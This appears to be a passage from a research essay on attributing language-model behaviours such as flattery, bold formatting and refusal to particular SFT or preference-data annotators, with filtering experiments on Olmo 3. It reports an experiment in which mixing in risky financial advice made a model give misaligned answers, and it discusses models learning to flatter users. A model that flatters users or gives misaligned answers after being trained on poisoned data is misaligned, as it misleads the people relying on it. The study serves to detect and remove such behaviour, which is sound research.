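They started from the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 after mid-training, a stage between pretraining and SFT. They fine-tuned it with LoRA on a 1% sample of the original SFT data, about 25,000 examples. They chose seven behaviours that seemed to appear with SFT, including bold formatting, presenting both sides of an issue, telling users that their feelings are valid, and refusing harmful requests.

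Rosser and Lee scored every example for each behaviour using four kinds of method: an AI judge that read the example, a classifier applied to its activations, an activation-similarity method like Xiao and Aranguri's, and influence functions approximated with EKFAC. They then removed the highest-scoring 10% or 25% of examples, retrained, and compared the result with removing the same number at random.

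For most behaviours, none of the methods beat random removal. Only about 0.2% of the examples contained a phrase like "your feelings are valid", but removing the 10% that scored highest for this behaviour did not reduce how often such phrases appeared in the model's responses. Deleting every bold marker from the training examples did not reduce the share of responses with bold text. Refusal was the clear exception. Filtering reduced it, and adding the highest-ranked refusal examples to a training set of coding problems brought it back.

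The methods did work when the researchers knew where the behaviour came from. They mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 harmless conversations, which made the model give malicious or otherwise misaligned answers to unrelated questions 18.7% of the time. They then removed 6,000 examples chosen in different ways:

| How they chose the 6,000 examples | Share of the risky examples removed | Misaligned answers |
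|---|---|---|
| At random | 50% | 13.9% |
| EKFAC | 71% | 12.2% |
| Activation similarity | 68% | 6.1% |
| Classifier on activations | 76% | 2.7% |
| AI judge | 97% | 0% |
| By source | 100% | 0% |

The last row is the closest to removing a subset of annotators by ID, since it needs only a record of where each example came from. It shows that removing data by source can eliminate a behaviour learned from one source. The other rows show that leaving in a quarter or a third of the source's examples can preserve some of the behaviour.

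Rosser and Lee suspect that the persistent behaviours were already present in the mid-trained model as part of an assistant-like persona, and that almost any SFT data would bring them out. Training on coding problems alone produced all of them except refusal, though bold text and validating feelings were weaker. The cheap model also limits what we can conclude, because it gave a usable, in-role answer only 49% of the time, compared with 98% for the published Olmo 3 model. Filtering may work better on preference data, since removing pairs reduced harmful compliance in OLMo 2.

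### Why a null result may not clear the annotators

If the behaviour persists after retraining without the suspected annotators' data, those annotators may still have contributed to it, even if there were enough runs to detect a change.

Removing the suspects' pairs may not stop the behaviour if other data teaches it too. If two vendors' teams both favour flattery, the model may keep flattering after the developer removes either team's pairs. The developer can remove both teams' pairs together, or add the suspects' pairs to a dataset that doesn't produce the behaviour. If flattery appears after the pairs are added, they are enough to cause it, even though the original model would have learned it without them.

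The behaviour may also survive in text that an earlier model wrote. ChatGPT's goblins persisted partly because developers reused model outputs as SFT examples, and some of Olmo 3's SFT examples came from a collection already in its mid-training data. If the suspects' judgements shaped an earlier model whose outputs are in the current SFT data, repeating only the preference stage will leave those outputs in place. Using chosen responses as SFT examples causes a similar problem within a single round of training. Ferrara and colleagues avoided it in their signature data by giving the chosen responses random names before SFT. An investigator should check how common the behaviour is at the checkpoint where retraining begins. If it is already common there, retraining has to start from an earlier checkpoint, without the affected SFT examples.

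The removal may also have been too small. In the worked example from the start, a tenth of the annotators choose flattery 90% of the time, the rest are indifferent, and β is 0.05. If the investigator identifies only some of the biased annotators and removes their pairs, the theoretical optimum changes as follows:

| Biased annotators removed | Flattering outputs | Log-odds of flattery |
|---|---|---|
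| None | 96% | 3.2 |
| A quarter | 92% | 2.5 |
| Half | 84% | 1.7 |
| Three-quarters | 70% | 0.9 |
| All | 50% | 0 |

Removing half of the suspect annotators' pairs achieves only about a quarter of the possible reduction in flattering outputs, and removing a quarter of them might look like a failure. The log-odds of flattery fall almost in proportion to the number of pairs removed, so they are a better measure of progress when the behaviour is very common. Removing the pairs in several steps, with a matched random removal at each step, would show whether the behaviour is declining faster than chance would explain.

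### Why a successful removal may not convict them

The behaviour may disappear because the retraining went badly. In one of Rosser and Lee's runs, filtering seemed to stop the model from citing ethical frameworks, but that model also scored like the mid-trained model on every other behaviour, which means it had barely become an assistant. A retraining test should therefore measure several unrelated behaviours as well as the suspected one.

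A developer who tests many suspects will also find some by luck, so the corrections for multiple testing apply here too.

If removing the suspected annotators' data changes the model's behaviour, the cause may still be the responses they had to choose between. In the HH-Harmless experiment, even the chosen responses were less safe than the model's own. Removing such pairs would probably make the model safer, even though the annotators had picked the better response each time. Having careful people relabel the pairs would reveal this, because they would make the same choices and the retrained model would be as unsafe as before.

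If relabelling changes the behaviour, the suspects' choices caused it, but the suspects may have been following their instructions or accepting a tool's suggestions. The developer can test this by having two groups of new annotators relabel the pairs, one with the suspects' instructions and tools and the other with the standard ones. If retraining removes the behaviour only with the second group's labels, the instructions or tools are responsible, and replacing the suspects would not have helped.
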